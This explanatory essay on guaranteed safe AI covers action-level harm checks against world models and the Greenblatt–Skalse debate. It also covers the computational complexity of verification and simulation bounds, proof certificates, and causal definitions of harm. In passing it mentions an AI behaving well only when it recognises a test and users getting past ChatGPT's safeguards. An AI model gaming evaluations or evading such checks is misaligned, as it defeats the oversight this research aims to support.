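# Is checking an action for harm easier than defining harm and modelling the world?

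## What does it mean to say that checking an action for harm is the easy part?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposed designs for AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee about their behaviour, such as a mathematical proof that the system will respect a given safety rule, or an upper limit on the probability that it will break one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and set out the parts that such a system needs. One part checks whether the AI's proposed action is safe, given a model of the world and a definition of harm. Some researchers consider this the easy part, at least compared with producing the model and the definition, while others think that the word "checking" obscures most of the difficulty.

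The proposal grew out of dissatisfaction with testing. Developers look for dangerous behaviour by trying a model on many inputs, which can find faults without showing that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways round its safety precautions within a day of its release. A system might also recognise the test environment and behave well only there. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that strong assurance for highly capable systems has to come from an explicit model of what a system's outputs would do in the world.

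### The three-part design

The world model is a mathematical or learned description that takes a situation and an output of the AI and predicts what is likely to happen next, usually with probabilities attached. How much detail it needs depends on the safety rules and the system's job. A model for checking a drug-design system, for example, needs a good deal of human physiology but can leave out road traffic. Within the model's scope, Dalrymple and colleagues ask that it include every future effect that bears on the safety rules, and that it err on the side of caution where this is feasible. It should also represent its own uncertainty, including both the ordinary kind that can be expressed as a probability and Knightian uncertainty, for which nobody can give a probability.

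A checker needs a world model because harm happens in the world, not in the AI's output. Without one, the checker can enforce rules about which outputs may follow which inputs, but not rules about outcomes.

The safety specification states precisely which outcomes are acceptable, describing them in the world model's terms. When the rule concerns harm, the core of the specification is a harm predicate, which defines whether a state, an outcome or a history counts as harm. The specification also sets how much risk is tolerable, a figure that, according to the paper, should ideally be decided by collective deliberation. An AI system can satisfy a specification completely and then has no reason to push further, whereas it might try to maximise an open-ended reward for ever.

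The verifier takes the world model, the safety specification and the AI system, or just one of the system's outputs, and reports a proof, a bound or an estimate. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no quantitative result. Ad hoc tests, standard test suites and automated searches for failures occupy the lower and middle levels. Only the top three levels count as strong: a search whose coverage can be measured after a finite time, a guaranteed upper bound on the probability of failure, and such a bound with a proof short enough for people to read. All of these results depend on the world model, so even a flawless proof may be worth little if the model is wrong about the world.

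The AI can stay a black box, because the guarantee comes from the verifier and the world model. This is a large part of the design's appeal, and it also means that any need to understand the AI becomes a need to understand the world model.

An action check computes or bounds the probability that one proposed action leads to harm, given a world model and a harm predicate. A guardrail runs this check before each action and blocks the action when the estimated risk is too high. Verifying a whole AI system can mean proving that it will behave safely on every input it might receive. An action check requires far less, because the situation is known and there is only one action to consider.

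### One action check, written out

In its simplest form the check is a single sum:

P(harm | s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P(harm | s′), summed over all possible next states s′

Take a household robot that is about to carry a kettle of boiling water across a kitchen while a small child plays on the floor. The letter s stands for the current state: where the robot, the kettle and the child are. The letter a stands for the proposed action, carrying the kettle straight to the table. Each s′ (read "s prime") is one state that the kitchen could be in afterwards. P means "the probability of", and the upright bar means "given". So P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of ending up in a particular next state, given the present state and the action, and it comes from the world model. P(harm | s′) is the probability that somebody is harmed, given that next state, and it comes from the definition of harm. The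 sign Σ is an instruction to add up the products. With invented numbers, the sum looks like this:

| Next state s′ | Probability of this state | Probability of harm in it | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle reaches the table, nothing spills | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Water spills away from the child | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Water spills within the child's reach | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The total is 0.0062, or about six in a thousand. If the owner tolerates one in a thousand, the guardrail blocks the action. The robot might then propose a longer route along the far counter. Suppose this route cuts the probability of a spill near the child to 0.0005 and leaves the probability of a spill elsewhere at 0.02. The total falls to 0.0005, which is within the owner's limit, so the guardrail allows the new route.

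A strict harm predicate would be either true or false for each state, so the last factor would always be 1 or 0. The fractions appear because "water spills within the child's reach" leaves open whether any of it touches the child. Splitting that state into finer ones until each is definitely harmful or not would make the definition simpler to apply, but the list of states much longer. The formula also covers only the next step, so it misses an injury that appears next week unless somebody extends the horizon, the number of future steps over which harm counts. And it evaluates each next state on its own, without comparing it to what would have happened to the child if the robot had done something else.

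Seen this way, the check naturally seems like the easy part, since the arithmetic takes three multiplications and an addition. The hard part seems to be finding out how often robots spill kettles and deciding what counts as harm.

### Greenblatt and Skalse

The question took its present form in 2024, in an AI safety forum discussion of a blog post by Yoshua Bengio. *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* sketched an AI that considers many hypotheses about the world, each a candidate world model, and rejects an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts major harm. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that "almost all the interesting work" lay in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm.

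Greenblatt saw the difficulty as finding out whether a predictive model "thinks" an action will end badly when people do not know this themselves and have no reliable short-term measurement to consult. He called this a very general version of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to report what it represents about the world, including what people cannot check. Part of his worry was that researchers following Bengio's plan might spend their time on getting the probabilities right. He thought a method for finding predictive hypotheses that people can understand would be very valuable even if the probabilistic part failed, while good probabilities alone would not clearly achieve much.

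When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues announced their paper on the forum, Greenblatt referred back to this comment and added two doubts about the version of the plan he associated with Dalrymple. He thought that building by hand a human-readable world model that predicts as well as the AI was very likely to be unworkable, even with vast amounts of AI labour. He also thought that proving things about such a model was likely to be unworkable, but he was less confident about this.

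Joar Skalse, joint first author of the paper with Dalrymple, disagreed about where the interesting work is. He wrote that formally defining harm and creating a world model are both difficult, but that once both exist it "may not be very hard" to detect whether a given action would result in harm. This is much weaker than saying that the check is easy, and he added that he might have misunderstood Greenblatt's point. In the same reply he agreed that checking proofs against a world model is likely to be hard, though not necessarily unworkable, since engineers already do similar things for other software in complex settings. The two remarks are compatible if detecting harm from one action and proving a guarantee are different tasks, as the verifier's scale suggests.

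Greenblatt answered that he would have no complaint if two conditions were met. First, people would need access to all the relevant latent variables (quantities that the model represents or needs but that nobody observes directly), and the model would have to predict these about as well as the AI does. Second, people would need a definition of harm in terms of those variables. He wrote that getting access to the variables is the ELK problem. He worried much less about the formal definition, because for most kinds of latent variable people could look at the values and judge for themselves, though he granted that this has some problems.

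Skalse replied that this depends on how the model is built. If someone trains a black-box model to predict raw sensory data and then tries to extract the latent variables from it, they probably do have to solve ELK or something like it, and he was not optimistic about that route. But one could instead train a model to directly predict the variables that the definition of harm uses. Nobody would understand its inner workings, and one might not trust it much without some further guarantee, but it would not be difficult to tell whether it predicted harm. People could also build the model by hand with the help of language models, and it might then be readable from the start. Greenblatt responded that he would count building such a readable model as solving an ELK problem.

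By this stage the two are partly arguing about how to classify the same work. When Skalse says "once this has been done", he means once there is a world model that one can already query about harm. His paper's design expresses the safety specification in terms of the world model, so by that standard a model to which no harm predicate can apply is unfinished. Greenblatt says that making the model possible to query in this way was the real work all along.

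The kettle table makes this job easy to overlook because a person wrote its rows in terms like "within the child's reach". If the robot's world model had learned only to predict the next few seconds of video from a kitchen camera, its next states would be grids of coloured dots. If the child were behind the table, no dot would show the burn, even if some pattern inside the model corresponded to it. The formula would still have s′ in both factors, but the world model's s′ would be a video and the harm predicate's s′ would be a fact about a child, so somebody would have to connect the two before the factors could be multiplied.

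Greenblatt and Skalse would still disagree on other points even if they agreed on terms. Greenblatt doubts that a model trained on cases people can label will also give correct answers in cases they cannot. Skalse was thinking of situations within the range of the training data, and of a world model that is not itself trying to deceive anyone. They also disagree about how much the model must predict. Skalse thinks it only has to predict the variables that matter for the specification. Greenblatt replies that almost anything in the world can influence those variables, so predicting them may be about as hard as predicting everything.

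### Four tasks

The exchange involves four tasks: defining harm, building the model, reading the model and running the check. The kettle robot can fail at any one of them while doing the others well. If its definition of harm covers only burns, it may shut the child in a cupboard to keep the floor clear, even if all its predictions are correct. If its model doesn't include toddlers running towards moving objects, it will underestimate the risk, however good the definition is. The video model may predict perfectly, but its owner may still be unable to tell what its predictions imply about the child. And a robot with a sound definition and an accurate, readable model may have to check so many next states, over so many steps, that it can't finish in time.

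Defining harm, modelling the world and checking an action are distinct tasks, but changing the definition can shift work from one to another. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so a rule against it needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot itself believes to be harmful. This removes much of the modelling but requires a reliable way to extract the chatbot's beliefs, which Dalrymple and colleagues describe as difficult for black-box models.

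Skalse also described a case in which three of the four tasks are almost trivial. Suppose the owner of a chess program wants to be sure that nobody can beat it within some number of moves. Harm here just means losing, a network could probably learn the rules very accurately (or a programmer could write them down), and anyone who knows the game can read a board position. Human testers might miss a winning line, but a verifier could try to prove, relative to those rules, that none exists. Running that check is the only large task left, and each extra move multiplies the number of replies by the opponent that the verifier has to cover.

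## How much computation does one check take when the model and the definition are given?

In the chess example, running the check was the only large task left. Now suppose that, in another domain, we have a perfect world model and a harm predicate that is either true or false of each state. The computation needed for a check then depends on the size of the model, the length of the horizon, and whether the user needs an exact probability or only an estimate.

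### A model small enough to list

An AI that runs a chemical plant proposes to raise the pressure. Raising it strains the plant with probability 0.1 and otherwise has no effect. Each hour afterwards, a strained plant fails with probability 0.02, recovers permanently with probability 0.5, and stays strained with probability 0.48. Failure is the only harm in this model.

The one-step sum from the kettle example can't find the risk here, because the failure may come many hours after the action. One could add up the chance of a failure in the first hour, the second hour and so on for ever, but there is a quicker way. Write x for the probability that a strained plant eventually fails. Either it fails within the hour, or it is still strained an hour later and faces the same probability x again:

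x = 0.02 + 0.48x

This gives x = 0.02/0.52, or about 0.0385. Since the action strains the plant one time in ten, the probability that it leads to harm is 0.1 × 0.0385, or about 0.0038.

The same method works for any model whose states fit in a list. Salmani and Derkinderen (2026), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, write one equation per state. A harmful state gets the value 1, and a state from which harm is unreachable gets the value 0. The value of any other state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by how likely each successor is. These equations have exactly one solution, which gives the risk from every state at once. The zeros must be set before solving, because a state that only leads back to itself would otherwise contribute the equation x = x, which any number satisfies.

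Solving n such equations with school algebra takes roughly n³ steps, so a thousand states need about a billion elementary operations, or about a second on a laptop. The work is even simpler with a fixed horizon. The checker computes the risk within one step, uses that to compute the risk within two steps, and continues to the horizon. For the plant, the risk is 0.0020 within one hour of strain and 0.0034 within three, so most of the risk comes early.

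For models like this one, Skalse seems to be right that detecting harm is not very hard once the model and the definition exist. The amount of computation still depends on the definition, since a definition that compares the outcome with what would have happened otherwise requires the checker to compute that alternative too.

### When there are too many states to list

A real plant has many parts, and forty parts that can each be either working or broken have 2⁴⁰ joint states, or about 1.1 trillion. Storing one probability for each state would take almost nine terabytes, and every additional part doubles the figure. This problem, called the state-space explosion, has troubled computer scientists for decades, and *Specification-Guided Path Shortcutting for Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Matsumoto, Watanabe and Waga, 2026) still describes it as a well-known obstacle. The paper's method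 fixes the property to be checked, then replaces some sequences of transitions with a single jump that leaves the answer unchanged. Similarly, one jump could replace all the plant's hours of strain, ending in failure with probability 0.0385 and in recovery otherwise. The paper's method often outperforms Storm, a standard tool for such calculations, particularly when the specification is complicated.

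Holtzen, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference*, show that even a model with few parts can take too long to check. In their example, the workers at each of several factories may begin or end a strike each day, with probabilities that differ between factories. The check calculates the probability that all the factories will be on strike at once within ten days. The same calculation could give the probability of harm at a plant where people get hurt only if all its parts are broken at once. Storm and Prism, another standard tool, could not get past 15 factories within a 30-minute time limit. Fifteen factories have only 32,768 joint states, but every joint state can lead to every other, so the full table of transitions has more than a billion entries.

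Much of this work is unnecessary. For a horizon of one day, starting with nobody on strike, the answer is the product of each factory's probability of striking, which a person could work out by hand. Holtzen and colleagues built a tool called Rubicon, which stores the paths leading to the target in a compressed form and uses the factories' independence. It handled systems with about ten times as many states before it also ran out of time. When the researchers made the factories depend on one another, the standard tools performed much worse, while Rubicon's performance hardly changed.

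The number of joint states is a poor guide to how much computation a check takes, because structure in the model can make the check much faster than going through every state. An engineer would not list a trillion states anyway. She would describe each part and the other parts that affect it, which might take a few pages. This leaves open whether every model with a short description has enough structure for some method to check it quickly.

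Even when the model and the definition are given, computing the exact probability of harm can be as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Suppose a fair coin toss sets each of n switches in the model, and harm follows exactly when the settings satisfy some formula. The probability of harm is then the number of satisfying settings divided by 2ⁿ, so a checker that reports it exactly has counted the formula's solutions. Such counting problems make up a class called #P, and no known method avoids exponential time on the worst of them. Most computer scientists believe none exists.

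Salmani and Derkinderen give a small example with two biased coins and the formula "c or not s", where c is true with probability 0.5 and s with probability 0.3. Three of the four combinations satisfy the formula, with probabilities 0.15, 0.35 and 0.35, so it is true with probability 0.85. With forty coins, there could be up to about a trillion combinations to add. Rewriting the formula in a suitable form can make the sum far shorter, but the rewritten formula may itself be very large.

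In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk studied the closely related problem of deciding whether a fixed sequence of actions reaches a goal with more than a required probability. The mathematics is the same if the "goal" is a harmful state. They proved that the problem is PP-complete for compactly described models, which makes it as hard as any problem in PP, the class of questions about whether more than half of all possible random outcomes pass a test. They note that PP and #P are roughly equal in power, and that AI researchers already knew #P from inference in belief networks, a common type of compact model, for which they cite Roth (1996).

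These results are about worst cases, which engineers can try to avoid. An engineer who keeps the parts of a plant fairly independent, for example, may get a model that is easy to check. But then ease of checking is a requirement on the model, and meeting it is part of the modelling work. A model learned from data to predict as well as possible might not meet it.

### Actions that start programs

An AI agent's proposed action may be to run a script it has just written, and the script's effects may depend on a computation of any length. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues proved that no checker can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether running the program will harm people. They built on the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently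 showed that no general procedure can solve it.

The proof shows that assuming a perfect checker exists leads to a contradiction. For any program T and input I, we can write a new program that runs T on I in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then commits a harmful act if T finishes. The new program does harm exactly when T halts on I, so the perfect checker's answer for the new program would also tell us whether T halts on I. Since this works for every T and I, the checker would solve the halting problem, which Turing and Church showed no algorithm can do.

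The theorem is weaker than the paper's title. It rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program, but a guardrail doesn't have to do that. It can approve only the programs it can prove harmless and refuse everything else, including plenty of harmless ones. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for restricted classes of programs and mention its use in train scheduling. They argue that such restrictions would be useless for a superintelligent machine, which would run arbitrary programs and take the state of the world as its input. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. It depends on how much valuable work an AI could do using only actions that a cautious checker can approve.

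Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in the preprint *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, shows that no verifier for a fully general AI can be infallible, answer in every case and run in reasonable time all at once. For one fixed finite system the answer is computable, but finding it can take an infeasible amount of computation. He also proves that no algorithm can tell in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after it next modifies itself. He concludes that verifiably safe general AI is impossible in principle. The narrower, practical lesson for someone designing an action check is that it should treat a self-modification like any other action that starts a program, and refuse it unless it comes with a proof.

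Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, propose instead building AI systems whose architecture guarantees that they stop after finitely many steps. The halting argument also no longer applies if only harm within the next H steps counts, because the checker can follow the program for H steps and look for harm. However, the checker can't detect harm that comes later. Alfonseca and colleagues mention a Turing machine, an idealised computer, with only five working states that runs for 47,176,870 steps before it stops. A checker with a horizon of a million steps would miss a harmful act placed after that computation.

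Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, claims that a limited horizon makes the check both possible and efficient. He first gives a version of the halting argument in which an agent takes a catastrophic action if and only if some program halts. He then describes finite horizons as a "decidable island", where a randomised procedure can decide in reasonable time whether the probability of catastrophic behaviour is zero. The procedure simulates the agent repeatedly and classifies it as safe if the estimated probability of catastrophe is below one quarter.

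This test can't support the claim, because an agent with a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would usually pass even though its risk is far from zero. A better threshold seems unlikely to help. An agent might toss coins and misbehave only if the results satisfy a particular formula, so its risk is zero exactly when the formula has no solution. Nobody knows a fast method, with or without randomness, that can tell for every formula whether it has a solution. A finite horizon makes the question answerable, since a checker could go through every possible run, but twenty coin tosses give about a million runs and forty give about a trillion.

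### Simulation

When an exact calculation is infeasible, the checker can run many simulations. In each one, it starts the model in the present state, applies the proposed action, runs the model to the horizon and records whether any harm occurred. Littman and colleagues note that drawing a next state from a compact model is easy even when the number of states is exponential, because the checker can set the parts one at a time with weighted coin tosses. The forty-part plant needs forty tosses per step.

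The number of runs needed depends on the risk to be ruled out, not on the number of states. Suppose the tolerable risk is one in a million. If the true risk were at least that high, the chance of seeing no harm in N independent runs would be at most (1 − 0.000001)ᴺ, which falls below 5% when N reaches about 3 million. So about 3 million harmless runs are enough to conclude, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below one in a million. More generally, a tolerable risk of r takes about 3/r harmless runs. If one run ends in harm, the checker needs about 4.7 million runs in total for the same conclusion.

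The same arithmetic applies to tests in the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if an autonomous vehicle drives a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably less than one in a million miles. But a vehicle with exactly that failure rate would have about a 37% chance of driving a million miles without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is lower would take about 3 million miles without a failure.

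If each run takes a second, three million runs take about 35 days on one processor, or 50 minutes on a thousand. A 50-minute wait could be acceptable before somebody opens a dam, but not before a household robot picks up a kettle. If a risk of one in a thousand is tolerable, the robot would need only 3,000 runs.

The 5% chance of error applies only to actions right at the limit. An action ten times as risky as the limit allows would have about a one in ten trillion chance of passing 3 million runs. An AI that consults a guardrail all day could keep proposing bad actions until one got through, but that one would most likely be borderline, because simulation is quite reliable at stopping actions that are far too dangerous.

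Measuring a small risk takes more work than showing that it lies below a limit. To estimate a risk of one in a million to within about 10%, ordinary simulation needs around 100 million runs. Rare-event methods need fewer because they make dangerous events more common in the simulation and then correct the estimate for that change. In the chemical plant, nine runs in ten are wasted because the action doesn't strain anything. The checker could start every run with the plant strained and multiply the estimated risk by 0.1. This takes about 2,500 runs instead of 26,000 for the same 10% precision.

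Larger reductions in computation are possible when an accident has to pass through stages. Suppose that harm with a probability of one in a million requires passing through six stages, each with probability 0.1. The checker can simulate each stage separately, starting from the situations in which the previous stage ended, and multiply the six estimates together. In the ideal case, where how a run enters a stage doesn't affect what follows, about 5,400 short runs per stage give the same 10% precision, for a total of roughly 32,000 runs instead of 100 million.

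These savings depend on knowing something about how the harm happens. Somebody has to choose the stages, and if another route to disaster skips them, the simulation may rarely sample that route, which would make the estimate too low. The method works best for accidents that engineers already understand, and helps much less with a plan so unfamiliar that nobody knows what the warning signs would be.

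### One action is not a plan

The plant calculation assumed that nothing the AI did after raising the pressure would matter. Suppose instead that it has a choice whenever the plant is strained. It can ease off, which gives the probabilities used so far, or it can keep pushing, in which case the plant has a 0.1 probability of failing and a 0.1 probability of recovering each hour. If it always keeps pushing, the equation becomes x = 0.1 + 0.8x, so x is 0.5 and the risk of the original action is 0.05, thirteen times the earlier figure.

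The risk of an action depends on what the agent does next, so calculating it requires assuming a policy, which is a rule that picks an action in every situation. The cautious choice is to assume the worst policy. *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2025) defines the corresponding quantity as the highest probability of reaching a given set of states under any policy, and computes it by starting with rough values for all states and repeatedly improving them. This calculation is manageable when the model has few enough states to list.

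But assuming the worst case can be too pessimistic to be useful. A robot that picks up a kettle could then pour it over the child, so under this assumption the robot would never be allowed to pick up a kettle. A guardrail would block the pouring when the robot proposed it, so the calculation should consider only the later actions that the guardrail would allow. It therefore has to include the guardrail's own future decisions.

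Checking only the next step can miss a danger until it is too late to avoid. When a car approaches a bend too fast, each small push on the accelerator passes a check that looks one second ahead, because the crash is still further away than that. By the time the check predicts a crash, every available action may lead to one, including braking. Blocking harmful actions helps only if a safe one remains, so the checker also has to make sure that each action it allows leaves a safe way to continue.

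Small risks also add up. Suppose a guardrail allows actions with up to a 1% risk of harm, and an AI takes 100 actions that each carry an independent 1% risk. Every action passes, but the probability that at least one causes harm is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If all the risk came instead from a single hidden fault that made either every action harmful or none of them, the total would stay at 1%.

A designer who can't count on such luck can divide the total acceptable risk among the actions. To keep the total below 1% over 100 actions, each action may carry a risk of at most 0.01%, and this works whether or not the risks are independent. But each check then needs 30,000 harmless simulation runs instead of 300, and the hundred checks together need 3 million instead of 30,000. For a fixed total risk, the total number of runs grows with the square of the number of actions. An AI that takes a million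 actions a day would need an enormous amount of computation, or a way to recognise with little computation that most of its actions carry no risk worth measuring.

So far the checker has known the current state. If the plant's sensors show only part of what is going on, a check takes even more computation, because the checker has to begin with a probability for each hidden state and average over them. The agent's later choices will then depend on everything it has observed by that point. If the sensors give one of just two possible readings each hour, there are almost 17 million possible histories after one day, and a full policy has to specify an action for each.

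### Finding a safe action and proving that it is safe

Rejecting a harmful action doesn't identify a safe alternative. For a single decision with ten alternatives, finding a safe one takes at most ten checks. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Littman and colleagues show that deciding whether a good fixed sequence exists in a compact model belongs to a harder complexity class than evaluating a given sequence. It is like guessing a sequence and then running a PP-complete check on it. If the plan can react to events and be any size, the problem is harder still, and its worst cases provably take exponential time.

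When the states fit in a list, checking a whole policy takes little more computation than checking one action, because the equations already give the risk from every starting state. In the forty-part plant, however, a guarantee for the whole policy must cover a trillion possible starting states, while checking one action starts from the plant's current state.

Checking is easier than searching for a plan, which seems to support the familiar idea that verifying is easier than generating. But checking for safety is harder than checking a finished sudoku grid, the usual example of that idea. A single bad run is enough to show that harm is possible, and anyone can replay it. To show that harm is very unlikely, one has to account for all the runs, and in general nobody knows how to do that with a short piece of evidence.

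Checking is much easier if somebody else supplies a proof. In the plant example, suppose the AI claims that a strained plant fails with a probability of at most 0.04. The checker can test this without solving the equation. It puts the claimed figure into the right-hand side and gets 0.02 + 0.48 × 0.04 = 0.0392, which is no more than 0.04, so the claim is correct. A false claim of 0.03 would give 0.0344, which is more than 0.03, so the checker would reject it. The same test works for any listed model. A proposed set of upper limits is valid if the limits on harmful states are at least 1 and no other state's limit is smaller than the weighted average of its successors' limits. The test works however the AI found its figures, so the checker doesn't have to trust it.

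Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this difference. They compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, which is much harder than confirming that the thing in one's hand is a needle, and they say a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check a formal proof. People would need to understand only that code, so they accept level 9 on their scale of verifiers and don't require the readable proofs of level 10. Solving the plant's equations exactly would also reach level 9. A finite number of simulated runs with a stated confidence comes closest to level 8, and methods that would cover every case only if they ran forever reach only levels 6 and 7.

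Gumbau Mezquita argues that having another AI do the verification can't help, because any supervisor able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own supervisor. This objection is serious for a supervisor that must judge whatever it sees for itself, but weaker for a small program that only checks proofs and blocks every action that arrives without one. The AI must then find the proofs, so it can't carry out safe actions that it fails to prove safe.

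The main disagreement is about how often that would happen. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that even fairly simple guarantees about software currently take a great deal of specialised labour. They hope that AI systems trained only to work with a theorem prover, and never exposed to the outside world, could take over most of it. Greenblatt's doubt about proofs concerned this stage, so having a proof checker that needs little computation does not resolve it.

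Proofs also have to stay short enough to process. For the forty-part plant, a table of upper limits would have a trillion entries, so a usable proof must use the plant's structure. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend splitting the proof into obligations for separate components, and give the example of two redundant components. If each fails with a probability of at most one in a thousand, and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail is at most one in a million. This proof takes one line, however many states the rest of the plant has. But it depends on the failures being independent, and it will pass the proof checker even if they aren't, for example because both components draw power from the same cable.

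## How can harm be defined in causal terms, and what does each definition ask of the model?

The harm predicates in the previous section depended only on states, so a failed plant counted as harm whatever made it fail. People usually also consider what caused the outcome. Suppose a patient with a severe disease takes a drug and dies the next day. If the disease would have killed her that day anyway, her doctor failed to save her but didn't harm her. If she was recovering and the drug stopped her heart, the doctor did harm her, even though the final state is the same.

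When a disease kills half of the people who have it, some patients will die whatever the doctor does. A guardrail that limits the probability of death to 1% might block every treatment, and would also block doing nothing. To allow a drug that saves lives but block one that kills people who would have recovered, the guardrail needs a definition of harm that refers to causes.

### Three kinds of question

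A structural causal model describes a situation using variables and a rule for each one that sets its value from its direct causes and some background factors. In a hospital, the variables might be whether a patient takes a drug and whether she survives, and the background factors might include her genes. Together, the rules and background factors determine the value of every variable. The model uses probabilities because nobody knows all the background factors of a particular patient.

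The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorted the questions one can ask of such a model into three levels. The lowest level covers questions about what people observe, such as how many patients who took the drug died. Hospital records can contain this number, but it is a poor guide to the drug's effect if doctors mostly prescribe the drug to the sickest patients.

The middle level covers questions about interventions, such as how many patients would die if everybody took the drug. To answer this, we replace the model's rule for who takes the drug with "everybody does" and leave the other rules unchanged. A randomised trial measures the same thing by letting chance decide who gets the drug.

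The highest level concerns counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened to the same individual had the action been different. An example is whether a patient who took a drug and died would have lived without it. To answer this with a causal model, one first works out which background factors are likely, given that she took the drug and died, then changes the action and runs the rules again with those factors. No trial can measure the answer directly, because nobody can both take the drug and not take it.

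The kettle calculation in the first section needed only the middle level, because it predicted what would follow from the proposed action. The definitions below also need the highest level.

### Comparing the outcome with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from what philosophers call the counterfactual comparative account, according to which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They turn this into a formula for the harm that an action did, once the outcome is known:

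h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}, summed over all outcomes y*

Here a is the action, x is the context that the action can't influence, and y is the outcome. The baseline is a default action, ā ("a bar"), and Y_ā is the outcome it would have produced for the same person. U is the person's utility, a number for how good things are for her. For each outcome the default might have led to, the formula takes the amount by which she would have been better off and weights it by that outcome's probability given what actually happened. The max means that outcomes in which she would have been worse off count as zero. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. Averaging h over the possible outcomes gives the expected harm before acting.

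Richens and colleagues illustrate this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. A mild drug cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A harsh drug cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Both drugs have an 80% survival rate, because half of the 40% not cured by the mild drug recover anyway.

In their causal model, three independent background factors determine whether a patient survives: whether she is robust enough to recover untreated, whether she is resistant to the mild drug, and whether she is allergic to the harsh one. Utility is 1 for survival and 0 for death, and the default is no treatment. A patient who dies after taking the harsh drug must be allergic, but the probability that she was robust is still 0.5. So h is 0.5 for each such death, and since 20% of patients who take the harsh drug die from it, its expected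 harm is 0.1. A patient who dies after taking the mild drug can't have been robust, so she would have died untreated too, and the drug's expected harm is 0.

Their first theorem says that the gain in expected utility over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. Either drug raises the chance of survival by 0.3. The mild drug has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm, while the harsh drug has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. An agent that maximises expected utility therefore has no reason to prefer the mild drug. To make the agent prefer it, they subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's aversion to causing harm.

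Harm aversion differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can scale her investment by a factor of up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises variable returns never makes the trade, however strong its aversion to risk, because it counts market fluctuations as effects of its own actions and prefers to shrink her investment. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if λ is at least about 12. Below that, it multiplies her investment by 20, so the definition alone doesn't make an agent cautious.

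Richens and colleagues also applied their definition to the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole. They used a statistical model that predicts the improvement in a patient's symptoms from the daily dose, which other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. The default was a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 milligrams a day, and with λ set to 100 the best dose fell to 17.3. Harm rises steeply with the dose near 19.3 milligrams, so a lower dose could cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the improvement by only 2%.

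However, the absolute amounts of harm are small. With the paper's parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 milligrams is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, against an expected improvement of about 10.4 points. The experiment is good evidence that one can compute harm under this definition for a model fitted to real trials, but weaker evidence that ignoring harm leads to bad doses.

### Causing an outcome below a default utility

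Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a different notion of causation and a different baseline. The formula above relies on but-for causation: an action causes an outcome if the outcome wouldn't have happened but for the action. Beckers and colleagues use a broader, contrastive definition. Action x rather than x′ caused outcome o rather than o′ under three conditions:

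- Both x and o actually happened.
- Changing x to x′ produces o′, possibly while holding some other variables at the values they actually had.
- The cause has no superfluous parts.

Under this definition, an action harms a person if its outcome has a utility below some default utility d, and if taking the action rather than some alternative caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default is a level of wellbeing, so it doesn't have to result from any particular action. Strict harm also requires that the alternative, with nothing held fixed, wouldn't have led to a worse outcome than the actual one.

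Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, add an amount:

harm = max{0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)}

The amount of harm is how far the utility of the actual outcome falls below the default utility or the utility of the alternative outcome, whichever is lower. If several alternatives qualify, the largest shortfall counts. In the paper's example, a waiter's customary tip is $20 and each dollar is worth 0.01 to him, so the default utility is 0.2. Alice has only $5. If she leaves $1, the harm is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because $5 was the most she could have given. If she leaves all $5, she does no harm, although the waiter ends up below the default. If she had $30, she would do no harm by leaving $20.

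The choice of default utility can change which action looks less harmful. Suppose a medicine keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5, while surgery either cures her (utility 1) or, with a small probability p, kills her (utility 0). If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery causes an expected harm of p, so surgery looks less harmful. If she is used to living on the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and surgery causes an expected harm of 0.5p, so the medicine looks less harmful.

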